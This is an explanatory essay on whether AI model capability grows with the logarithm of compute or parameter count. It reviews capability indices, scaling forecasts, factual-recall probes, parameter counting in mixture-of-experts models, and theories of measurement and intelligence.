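Here σ is the standard sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The number s sets how steeply the score rises with capability, and it is small for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks. A program searched for the values of C, H and s that best matched all 1,324 scores at once. Because the benchmarks overlap, the fit puts models on one scale even when they never took the same test. The program did not use release dates or training compute, so any relationship between capability and compute in the results was not built into the method.

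The scale's units and zero point are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten and dividing every steepness by ten would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would adding a constant to every capability and difficulty. They put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, but it would be meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 66 percent more capable. Because the scale has no natural zero, it also can't be used to test Barak's original claim that power is *proportional* to a logarithm. It can only be used to test whether each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, and even that depends on the decision to link capability and score with a sigmoid.

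A single number also misses some of a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, as the team acknowledged. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software engineering test and worse on a test involving images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for about 81 percent of the variation between models.

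To measure the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues compared models within the same family, where the training methods and data stay the same. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models each. For each family, they fitted a straight line to capability against the natural logarithm of compute. The table gives the slopes and, as an illustration, how much extra compute would produce the capability difference of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 if methods had not changed.

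| Family | Slope per unit of ln F | Capability gained from 10 × compute | Compute needed to gain 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | × 340 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | × 190 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | × 6,300 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 | × 520 |

At the average slope, ten times more compute would raise a model's score from 50 to about 60 percent on a benchmark with a steepness of 1. If all the models in a family train on the same number of tokens, compute is proportional to the number of parameters, N, so the slope for parameters is the same.

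This is the best direct evidence for Barak's rule, but it is thin. The average is based on only twelve models, all from one company, and the slopes differ enough to change the last column by a factor of more than 30. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 gained so much less from compute, and were suspicious of that result. They also expected a straight line before they fitted one, and four points are hardly enough to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. In a second version of the analysis, they added Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, whose slope was 0.15. When they fitted every model with known compute together, regardless of family, the slope rose to 0.22. That figure is probably too high, because later models tend to have both more compute and better training methods.

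*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) applies the same idea to single questions. It uses item response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests, to estimate a model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and shows that several known scaling laws follow from the theory. This lets a test adapt to the model by giving harder questions after correct answers. According to Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026), as few as 50 questions can then give a forecast as accurate as one from a full set of 10,000 or more.

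### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to a growing set of results and uses a different scale. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 167. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

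Epoch AI tracks the index against time because the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published how much compute they used. If the index rose with the logarithm of compute, and compute grew by the same factor each year, the index would rise by the same amount each year. But developers also improve their methods over the same period, so the trend over time cannot isolate the effect of compute.

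Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute on their own scale, where the best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year. They estimated that better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year with no increase in compute. The remaining 0.25 or so would correspond to compute growing by a factor of roughly 4.5 a year, at the average slope. The split is very uncertain because it depends on the slopes from the Llama families. The estimate for methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so they could account for as little as a fifth of the progress or nearly all of it.

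### What score can a compute budget buy?

A developer planning a model may care less about the average effect of compute than about the best score others have reached with the same amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 7,000 models, most of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that 98 percent of the models at a given amount of compute should fall below. The models included some that developers had improved after the main training run, for example by teaching them to follow instructions.

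For a budget of 10²⁴ operations, enough to train about 90 billion parameters on 20 tokens each, the fitted curves gave the following attainable scores:

- 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions
- 70 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks
- 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, which tests academic and professional knowledge
- 54 percent on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions
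- 54 percent on a test of reasoning about stories
- 42 percent on graduate-level science questions

A sigmoid in the logarithm of compute described these limits about as well as a more flexible curve, and was slightly more accurate for models released after the period used for fitting. This is consistent with the S-curves derived from loss, but it is not direct evidence against logarithmic growth, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a straight line in the logarithm of compute.

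They also checked whether a curve from one period still held in the next. It did on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept exceeding the old limit. In another analysis, based on parameter count and release date, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 to 94 percent on the MATH problems but only from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. A forecast from size or compute can therefore stay accurate for years on one benchmark and go badly out of date on another.

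### How far ahead can forecasts reach?

Many of the benchmarks in these studies ask a model to choose among given answers. Writing out a solution is closer to most real uses, and it lets the model make several attempts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied this with Pythia, a family of eight models that have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 school mathematics problems and 128 competition problems, and estimated its pass rate, the average chance that at least one of a given number of attempts at a problem would succeed. The pass rates on the school problems followed

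−ln(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ × F^−α

where E₀, C₀ and α are fitted constants. Apart from E₀, this is the same S-curve as the one for answers of T tokens. E₀ adds a ceiling that more compute cannot lift.

The curve depended heavily on the number of attempts. With one attempt, E₀ was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above about 14 percent. With 10,000 attempts, E₀ vanished and α rose from 0.12 to 0.375, so extra compute helped much more. The low ceiling applies to the Pythia models and their training, not to language models in general, since much newer models of similar size do well on harder competition problems.

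The team then held out the results of the largest model and tried to predict them from models that used less compute. The predictions were reliable only if the forecast was fitted to data that included a model within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the limit was closer to a factor of 30. With larger gaps in compute, the fitted constants were unstable.

Forecasts for single tasks can fail even when they extrapolate only a little. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple curve on only 18 of them (39 percent) as the models' prediction loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose before falling, varied erratically or showed no trend.

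Small differences in method could also change the result. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the scores of one research group's models improved along a smooth curve, while those of another group's models rose and fell. The groups trained their models on some of the same text but used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices. In another case, a trend seemed to be missing only because the models' losses were too similar to reveal it.

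These failures are compatible with the smoother results of Ho and colleagues, because an average over many benchmarks can rise steadily even when most of the individual scores do not. A logarithmic trend in the average is therefore a poor guide to any particular skill, including one that a developer might be worried about.

Forecasts also depend on the training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that loss tracks capability closely across models of different sizes and designs as long as the training text stays the same. When it differs, the comparison can depend on which passages are used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared two large collections of web text used for training. One appeared to produce better models for answering questions when they measured loss on ordinary web pages, but the other appeared better when they measured it on computer code. A developer who changes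 the training text along with the size can no longer rely on the curve fitted to earlier models.

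## What does parameter count itself still predict?

Barak's rule derived a model's power from its parameter count alone. The rule is easiest to defend within one family of models, where little changes except size and training compute. Across families and years, developers change size, data and method independently. In those comparisons, parameter count is a poor guide to how well a model reasons, but still a good guide to how many obscure facts it knows.

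### Reasoning in ever smaller models

In 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed the "densing law." For each model, they estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score, then divided this "effective size" by the model's actual size. Across 29 open models, the highest ratio doubled about every three and a half months. At that pace, the parameters needed for a fixed score fall by a factor of about 11 each year.

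The rate of improvement that the law implies is doubtful. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general exam questions. That is a tenfold reduction in roughly three years, whereas the law implies more than a thousandfold, to under 60 million parameters. In the LessWrong post *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) object that Xiao and colleagues used very small models of their own as the reference and ignored obvious confounding factors, such as the far greater compute that developers now use to train small models.

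Estimates of algorithmic progress avoid this last problem by tracking compute instead of parameters. Ho and colleagues credited 0.3 units a year to better methods. At the average slope for the Llama families, this means that the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of about six each year, with a plausible range from 2 to 20. If developers had kept N and D in proportion, a sixfold reduction in compute would have cut parameters by a factor of only 2.4. Training small models on much more text could explain part of the gap between 2.4 and 11.

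OpenAI's models show how far method can outweigh scale. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 2.65. With unchanged methods, a gain of that size would take about 28 times as much training compute. Epoch AI has judged that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has published neither figure. The comparison reflects more than training, because GPT-5 also does much more computation before it answers at that setting.

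Li used scores published by developers to compare how well several benchmarks indicate the size of open models. The table gives R², the share of the variation in scores that a straight line in log N accounts for, and the yearly change in score among models of equal size. The last row is Li's own test.

| Test | Models | R² with log N | Change per year at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | +24 points |
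| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 25 | 0.69 | +10 points |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 30 | 0.71 | +7 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | +0.4 points |
| Li's test of obscure facts | 93 | 0.91 | +1.1 points |

Size still accounts for about half the variation in scores on the science questions. But if a model scored 40 percent one year, a model of the same size released the next year would have scored about 64 percent. We can therefore tell little about how well a model reasons from N without its release date. The samples are small, and developers tend not to publish scores for models that do badly, but the contrast between reasoning and recall is large.

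### Which parameters count?

"Parameter count" has also become ambiguous. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters the model uses on one token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion total parameters but only 32 billion active ones. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, so its two counts are equal.

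The active count determines how much computation a model needs per token. For a mixture-of-experts model, training compute is about 6 × active parameters × D, so Kimi K2 needs about as much compute per training token as a dense model with 32 billion parameters. A developer can raise the total count by adding experts, with little effect on F. Barak's rule would give very different answers for the two counts, since the base-ten logarithm of Kimi K2's parameter count is 12 for the total and 10.5 for the active parameters.

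The developers of most leading models publish neither number, so analysts usually estimate size from a model's price and how fast it produces text. These estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more, because price and speed also depend on the hardware, the number of requests processed together and the profit margin.

### A test of obscure facts

Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, proposed estimating a model's size from its factual knowledge. A method for solving equations works on countless problems, and developers may find ways to fit it into fewer parameters. But the founding year of a small university can't be worked out from other facts, so a model has to store it. If some parameters hold methods and others hold facts, better training should reduce only the space needed for methods.

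Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven equal tiers of obscurity. One question in the easiest tier is about the capital of Norway, one in the fifth is about when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and one in the seventh is about which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill. About 40 percent of the questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and a quarter were about individual computer scientists. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. After removing 89 questions that were ambiguous or wrong, Li averaged each model's accuracy over the seven tiers.

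Across 93 open models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the results followed

accuracy ≈ 24 + 15.9 × log₁₀(N in billions)

in percentage points, with an R² of 0.910. The line gives 24 percent for a model with a billion parameters, 40 percent for 10 billion, 56 percent for 100 billion and 72 percent for a trillion. It cannot continue forever, since it reaches 100 percent at about 60 trillion.

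Letting a model reason before answering made little difference to its accuracy. In 30 comparisons, each of one model with and without reasoning, accuracy rose by 2.3 points on average and fell in some cases. The extra computation can help a model retrieve a fact, but it can't supply one that the model never stored.

### How much of the line comes from the test's design?

Li used six "landmark" models to sort the questions into seven tiers. Five were open models with about 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and 1,000 billion parameters, and the sixth was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the 32-billion-parameter model answered it correctly and the 7.6-billion-parameter model did not. Questions that none of the six answered correctly went into the seventh tier. Li dropped about 15 percent of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark model had answered them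 correctly and a larger one had not.

This procedure builds in much of the straight line. Each landmark should get roughly one more tier right than the one before, and the landmarks' sizes are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. From the smallest open landmark to the largest, size grows by a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 tenfold steps, and the expected gain is four tiers out of seven, or 57 points. The expected slope is therefore about 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the 15.9 that Li measured. The slope varies widely between tiers. Accuracy rises by 30 points per tenfold increase in the fourth tier, but by only 7 in the first and 2 in the seventh. The line comes from averaging S-curves with different midpoints, as it does with the mixed benchmarks.

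Li checked the fit by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its size from the others. This guards against one unusual model distorting the line, but not against the effect of the tiers, because they stay the same throughout. Tests that nobody sorted by model size give better support for a logarithm. The fit on SimpleQA had an R² of 0.90, though with only ten models. Li also cites a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues, which found that accuracy on rare facts rose almost perfectly linearly with log N within the BLOOM family of models.

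The study's design explains the shape of Li's line better than it explains how closely the models follow it. Landmarks from three developers could not have made models from 16 other developers, with different training text and release dates, fall so close to the same line. For recall, unlike reasoning, parameter count remains informative even when models differ in many other ways.

### Total parameters and the passage of time

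Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's sample, total parameters gave an R² of 0.67 and active parameters 0.41. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, since a fact in an expert that the router rarely selects is still available when a question requires it.

Sturb and LawrenceC think R² exaggerates the gap between total and active parameters as predictors. Most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range of inputs lowers R² even when the underlying relationship is strong. In the first version of Li's analysis, predictions of a model's size from active parameters were typically off by a factor of 1.69, compared with 1.49 for total parameters, so total parameters were only modestly better.

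Li also tested whether accuracy on facts at a fixed model size rose over time, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy would have risen by about 15 points a year. The estimated rise was 1.6 points a year (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to +4.0). Sturb and LawrenceC had tested the first version of this result in several ways, such as allowing for differences between developers and removing the open landmarks, and the trend stayed far below the densing law's prediction in every test.

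The result rules out a doubling every three and a half months, but not slower progress. In Li's fit, doubling the number of parameters adds about 4.5 points. At 4 points a year, the top of the interval, models would therefore take about 14 months to know as much as earlier models twice their size. Li says the test falsifies the densing law. Sturb and LawrenceC reply that it refutes the law only for factual recall, which Xiao and colleagues had not meant the law to cover.

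### Reading the line backwards

A closed model's size can be estimated from its accuracy, but only roughly, because accuracy grows with the logarithm of size. A tenfold increase in size adds only 15.9 points, so an error of 5 points in accuracy changes the estimated size by a factor of two. Even for open models, Li's 90 percent prediction band extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction.

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. It subtracted a point for each wrong answer but, contrary to its own description, raised any negative tier score to zero. This adjustment helped small models most, because they guess more often when they don't know an answer. It therefore flattened the line relating score to model size, so that a high score corresponded to a much larger model. When Sturb and LawrenceC removed the adjustment and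 dropped 131 questions that they considered faulty, the estimate fell to 1.5 trillion, with an uncertainty band from about 0.3 to 8.3 trillion. They argued that the method was too sensitive to such choices and did not claim that 1.5 trillion was right.

Li conceded the point in a reply to the post, saying that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version of July 2026 no longer penalises wrong answers. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. At that end, the fitted line is based on only a handful of open models with a trillion parameters or more.

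Refusals are another source of error because the test counts "I don't know" as a failure. The revised line gives estimates of about 890 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 240 billion for the later Claude Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model, and treats such estimates as lower bounds. They give some indication of how much a model will tell a user, but they do not establish its size.

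### Size and the popularity of the topic

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested recall without sorting the questions by model size. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas. The verification service SourceVerify checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details against public databases, and another language model judged whether the reference was relevant. The quality score, from 0 to 1, combined accuracy and relevance.

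The main analysis used 16 dense models from four families, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues found that

quality ≈ σ(1.48 × log₁₀ N + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where σ is the standard sigmoid, N is in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex database. They used S as a stand-in for how much text on the topic the models had seen in training, which they could not observe directly. The table shows what the equation predicts for a common topic and a rare one.

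| Parameters | Topic with 1 million works | Topic with 100 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.40 |

The second increase in size multiplies N by a smaller factor than the first, yet it brings a larger gain on the rare topic. On the common topic, its gain is smaller. A straight line in log N fits only the middle of each curve, and where that middle lies depends on how common the topic is. According to the fitted constants, a tenfold increase in parameters improves quality as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works.

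The equation accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in quality. Size alone accounts for 42 percent, and the popularity of the topic adds 18. The total is lower than Li's 91 percent partly because each data point is one model's score on a single topic, based on about ten references. When Smith and colleagues averaged each model's quality over all the topics, a straight line in log N accounted for 79 percent of the variation.

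Larger models can recall less widely cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations when the model had 8 billion parameters, but 806 when it had 405 billion. At the low end of the size range, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could confirm only 22. Eight of its nine political science references were the same book with different publication years.

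Scoring well on the rarest topics takes very large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion total parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout, which has only 32 works in the database. Smith and colleagues extrapolated far beyond the data to estimate that a score of 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters. The constants they published give about 33 trillion, which is also far outside the data.

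The study covers only academic references in English, and it is observational, so it can't prove that more training text on a topic causes better recall. One of the five researchers co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four organised the validation and left his ratings out of the results. SourceVerify agreed with human reviewers on 94 percent of ratings and never accepted an invented reference as real.

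Smith and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models do worse than dense models with the same total number of parameters, whereas Li found that they store slightly more knowledge. Both nevertheless found a clear trend when they plotted the models by total size.

### Why recall could follow a logarithm

The amount of factual knowledge a model can store grows in proportion to its parameter count, not to the logarithm of that count. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter by training models on made-up facts, and Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6. One bit can distinguish between two equally likely answers. Picking an institution's founding year from about 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits, and linking the year to that institution takes additional storage.

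Suppose each fact takes 100 bits in all, and a model stores 2 bits per parameter. Each fact then needs 50 parameters, so a model ten times larger can hold ten times as many facts. (The calculation ignores the parameters that a model needs for grammar and reasoning.)

The logarithm comes from the questions. Rank all M facts by how often people ask about them, and suppose that they ask about the r-th most common fact in proportion to 1/r. This pattern is a form of Zipf's law, which also roughly describes how often people use different words. If a model stores the K most common facts, the share of questions it can answer is

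(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) ≈ (ln K + 0.577) / (ln M + 0.577)

With a billion facts, the denominator is about 21.3. Storing the top million gives a numerator of 14.4, enough to answer 68 percent of questions. Storing the top ten million gives 16.7, or 78 percent. Every further tenfold increase adds about 11 percentage points until all billion facts are stored. Because K is proportional to N, the share of questions answered rises with log N.

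The argument does not depend on exact storage figures. If a parameter held 4 bits instead of 2, the line would be about 3 points higher but have the same slope. Storage also does not have to grow in exact proportion to size. Smith and colleagues propose instead that facts share the same space inside the network, and that rare facts get lost in the interference from common ones. In their account, the number of facts that survive this interference grows as a power of N. The logarithm of a power of N is a multiple of log N, so the share of questions answered would still grow with log N, though with a different slope.

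The result depends much more on how often we assume people ask about each fact. The table shows the same calculation for a billion facts when people ask about the r-th fact in proportion to 1/r^a, for three values of a.

| Facts stored | Parameters needed | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 million | 24% | 68% | 97% |
| 10 million | 500 million | 39% | 78% | 98.6% |
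| 100 million | 5 billion | 63% | 89% | 99.5% |
| 1 billion | 50 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in size helps by the same amount only if the exponent a is 1. With a smaller exponent, obscure questions are common and each tenfold increase helps more than the last. With a larger one, a small model can already answer nearly everything people ask. Smith and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.23 for how often 65,000 concepts appear in scholarly work, with values from about 1 in broad fields to between 3 and 4 in narrow ones. The questions people ask a chatbot may follow another pattern, so there is no general reason to expect capability in everyday use to grow exactly with the logarithm of size.

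The calculation also assumes that models learn the most common facts first. Li's results support this if "common" refers to how often texts state the particular fact, not how often they mention its subject. Few of the many texts that mention a famous bridge include the year it opened. Among the best-known institutions and places in the test, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right founding year only 47 percent.

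Li explains the logarithm by saying that the number of facts above a frequency cutoff grows logarithmically with the position of the cutoff. Under the 1/r pattern this is wrong, because lowering the cutoff tenfold includes ten times as many facts. The share of questions those facts answer does grow logarithmically when questions are sampled according to how often people ask them, but Li did not sample them that way.

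However, the equal tiers have much the same effect. Under the 1/r pattern, the facts ranked from 1,000 to 10,000 get about as many questions as those ranked from 10,000 to 100,000, and so on down the list. Taking 200 questions from each obscurity tier imitates that pattern if the tiers are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If a test instead drew facts at random from the full billion, accuracy would rise in direct proportion to N. The model that stores a million facts would score 0.1 percent, and the model that stores ten million would score 1 percent.

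## What would make a number a measure of power?

The same growth in factual knowledge can look logarithmic on one test and proportional on another, depending only on how the tester picks the questions. To choose between the two curves, we need to know what the score is supposed to count and what kind of scale it uses.

### Rankings, distances and ratios

In *On the theory of scales of measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four levels by how much their numbers mean. According to Penn State's *Attribute Measurement Scales*, he wanted to help social scientists measure things they cannot simply count. Most of the examples in the table come from *S. S. Stevens Revisited*.

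| Scale | What the numbers show | Example | Changes that lose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Players' shirt numbers | Any swap of labels |
| Ordinal | Which is greater | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | How far apart | Temperature in Celsius | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive one |
| Ratio | How many times as much | Length, temperature in kelvin | Multiplying by a positive constant |

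The difference between 10°C and 20°C is the same as between 0°C and 10°C. But a 20°C day is not twice as hot as a 10°C day, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the point where water freezes. In kelvin, which start from absolute zero, the warmer day is about 3.5 percent hotter. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness only ranks minerals by which scratches which, so the size of the gaps between its numbers has no meaning.

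The claim that power grows logarithmically only makes sense if equal gaps mean something, as they do on an interval or ratio scale. The claim that it grows as the square root requires a ratio scale, because a square root multiplies power instead of adding to it. On an ordinal scale neither claim means anything. Suppose that testers can rank four models from weakest to strongest but know nothing else about them. They could label the models in any of these ways:

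| Parameters | First labelling | Second labelling | Third labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 billion | 2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100 billion | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 32 | 1,000 |

The first set of labels follows a logarithm, the second a square root and the third a straight line. All three give the same ranking, so no ranking can settle the dispute between Barak and his critic.

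The capability scores of Ho and colleagues look like an interval scale only because they assumed that a sigmoid links capability to test scores. Replacing every capability and difficulty with its exponential, and rewriting the sigmoid to match, would give exactly the same predicted test scores but turn the straight line against the logarithm of compute into a power law. The same problem arises in the statistics of school tests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a long-running disagreement between researchers who treat such scores as interval or ratio scales and others who consider the scale convenient but not inherently meaningful.

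Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to using Stevens' system as a guide for designing statistical software. But the argument about labels doesn't depend on his categories, only on two sets of numbers fitting the evidence equally well and giving different curves.

### Success across many environments

One way to get more than a ranking is to define power mathematically. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is any game, puzzle or task that responds with observations and rewards. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

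Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and the total never exceeds 1 in any environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They justified giving simple environments more weight with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

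A toy example has only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 5 and 10 bits and weights of 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A generalist that earns rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 in them has a weighted total of 0.163. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment, 0.1 in the simplest and nothing in the other has a total of only 0.026. Because success in one complex environment adds so little, Legg and Hutter rated IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have paid off.

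The limit on rewards fixes the unit and caps the measure. AIXI, a theoretical agent that takes every computable environment into account, has the highest possible value. Universal intelligence therefore can't keep rising with the logarithm of N, or with any other unbounded function.

The main practical defect is that no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition does not have to serve as a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to make the definition usable in practice.

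A second defect is that the ranking can change with the computer language, or "reference machine", because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In the toy example, suppose that a different machine has the specialist's game built in, so that this game takes 2 bits to describe and the simplest environment now takes 10. The specialist then has a total of 0.250 and the generalist 0.038. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines and expected the choice among those to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they had no complete solution.

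*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. The weights matter a great deal for measuring power over the real world. Running a hospital would take a very long program to describe, so it would get very little weight, and an agent that learned to do it perfectly would gain almost nothing in universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether humans, whose brains specialise in information from human senses, would rate much higher than some learning algorithms.

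### How small a target?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that starts from a single outcome. To apply it, we rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and calculate

optimisation power = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

Optimisation power is measured in bits. Suppose a delivery company could send its van along any of a billion routes. A planner that finds a route in the best thousandth has exerted about 10 bits of optimisation power, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A planner that finds one in the best millionth has exerted about 20 bits, which is only twice as many even though the target is a thousand times smaller.

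This measure is therefore a logarithm, and even random guessing follows Barak's rule when we measure it in bits. A program that tries a thousand random routes and keeps the best will typically find one in about the best thousandth of all routes, which is roughly 10 bits. A million tries give roughly 20. If making a model ten times larger had exactly the same effect as making ten times as many guesses, its optimisation power would grow with the logarithm of its size. If we counted guesses instead of bits, the same growth would be proportional to size.

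Bits have the advantage of adding up across independent problems. If the planner also finds a loading plan in the best thousandth, only one combination in a million is at least as good on both counts, so the two plans together score about 20 bits. But adding bits can mislead when one program solves many problems. Yudkowsky noted that when people see that an obvious program produced many solutions, all the solutions together impress them no more than writing the program does.

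The number of bits also depends on which outcomes count as possible and how likely each would be without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, assumes a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. If the company counts only a million sensible routes as possible, and these include the best thousand, then finding one of those thousand counts as 10 bits instead of 20, even though the van takes the same route.

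In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader objected that the measure seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem and ignored the number of attempts. A participant in a later discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, replied that it already accounts for the use of resources such as processor cycles and memory, presumably because an agent that wastes them achieves less. But it does so only if resource use affects the outcome being ranked. Another reader compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many peaks. The two end points might be equally rare, but the second search seems to take more ability. Yudkowsky answered that bits measure only the result, and that difficulty depends on who is searching.

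Dividing by time does not solve the problem. Commenting on MinibearRex's 2012 rerun of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Richard Kennaway suggested bits per second, then pointed out that this would rise with clock speed, though speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits in a single domain, and expected that for most real problems nobody could calculate the exact number of bits.

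### Skill or the ability to learn?

A young child learns quickly but can do much less than an adult. Whether the child is less intelligent depends on whether intelligence means having skills or acquiring them. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill over some range of tasks, with more credit for tasks less like those it has already encountered. Chollet argued against measuring skill alone because a developer could give a system any level of skill by supplying unlimited training data or built-in knowledge.

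Measuring skill per token of training data, instead of skill alone, can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a model trained on 20 billion tokens scores 50 percent on a test, and a larger one trained on 200 billion scores 60 percent. The larger model is more skilled, but it gained only 0.3 points per billion tokens, compared with 2.5 for the smaller one. This calculation is much cruder than Chollet's definition, because it ignores prior knowledge and how new the test questions are. If skill rises with the logarithm of training data, skill per token falls steeply as models are trained on more data.

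Chollet's formal definition of intelligence, like Legg and Hutter's, uses algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest programs, so researchers can only approximate it. He also designed the ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. The usual score is the share of puzzles solved, which doesn't directly measure efficiency.

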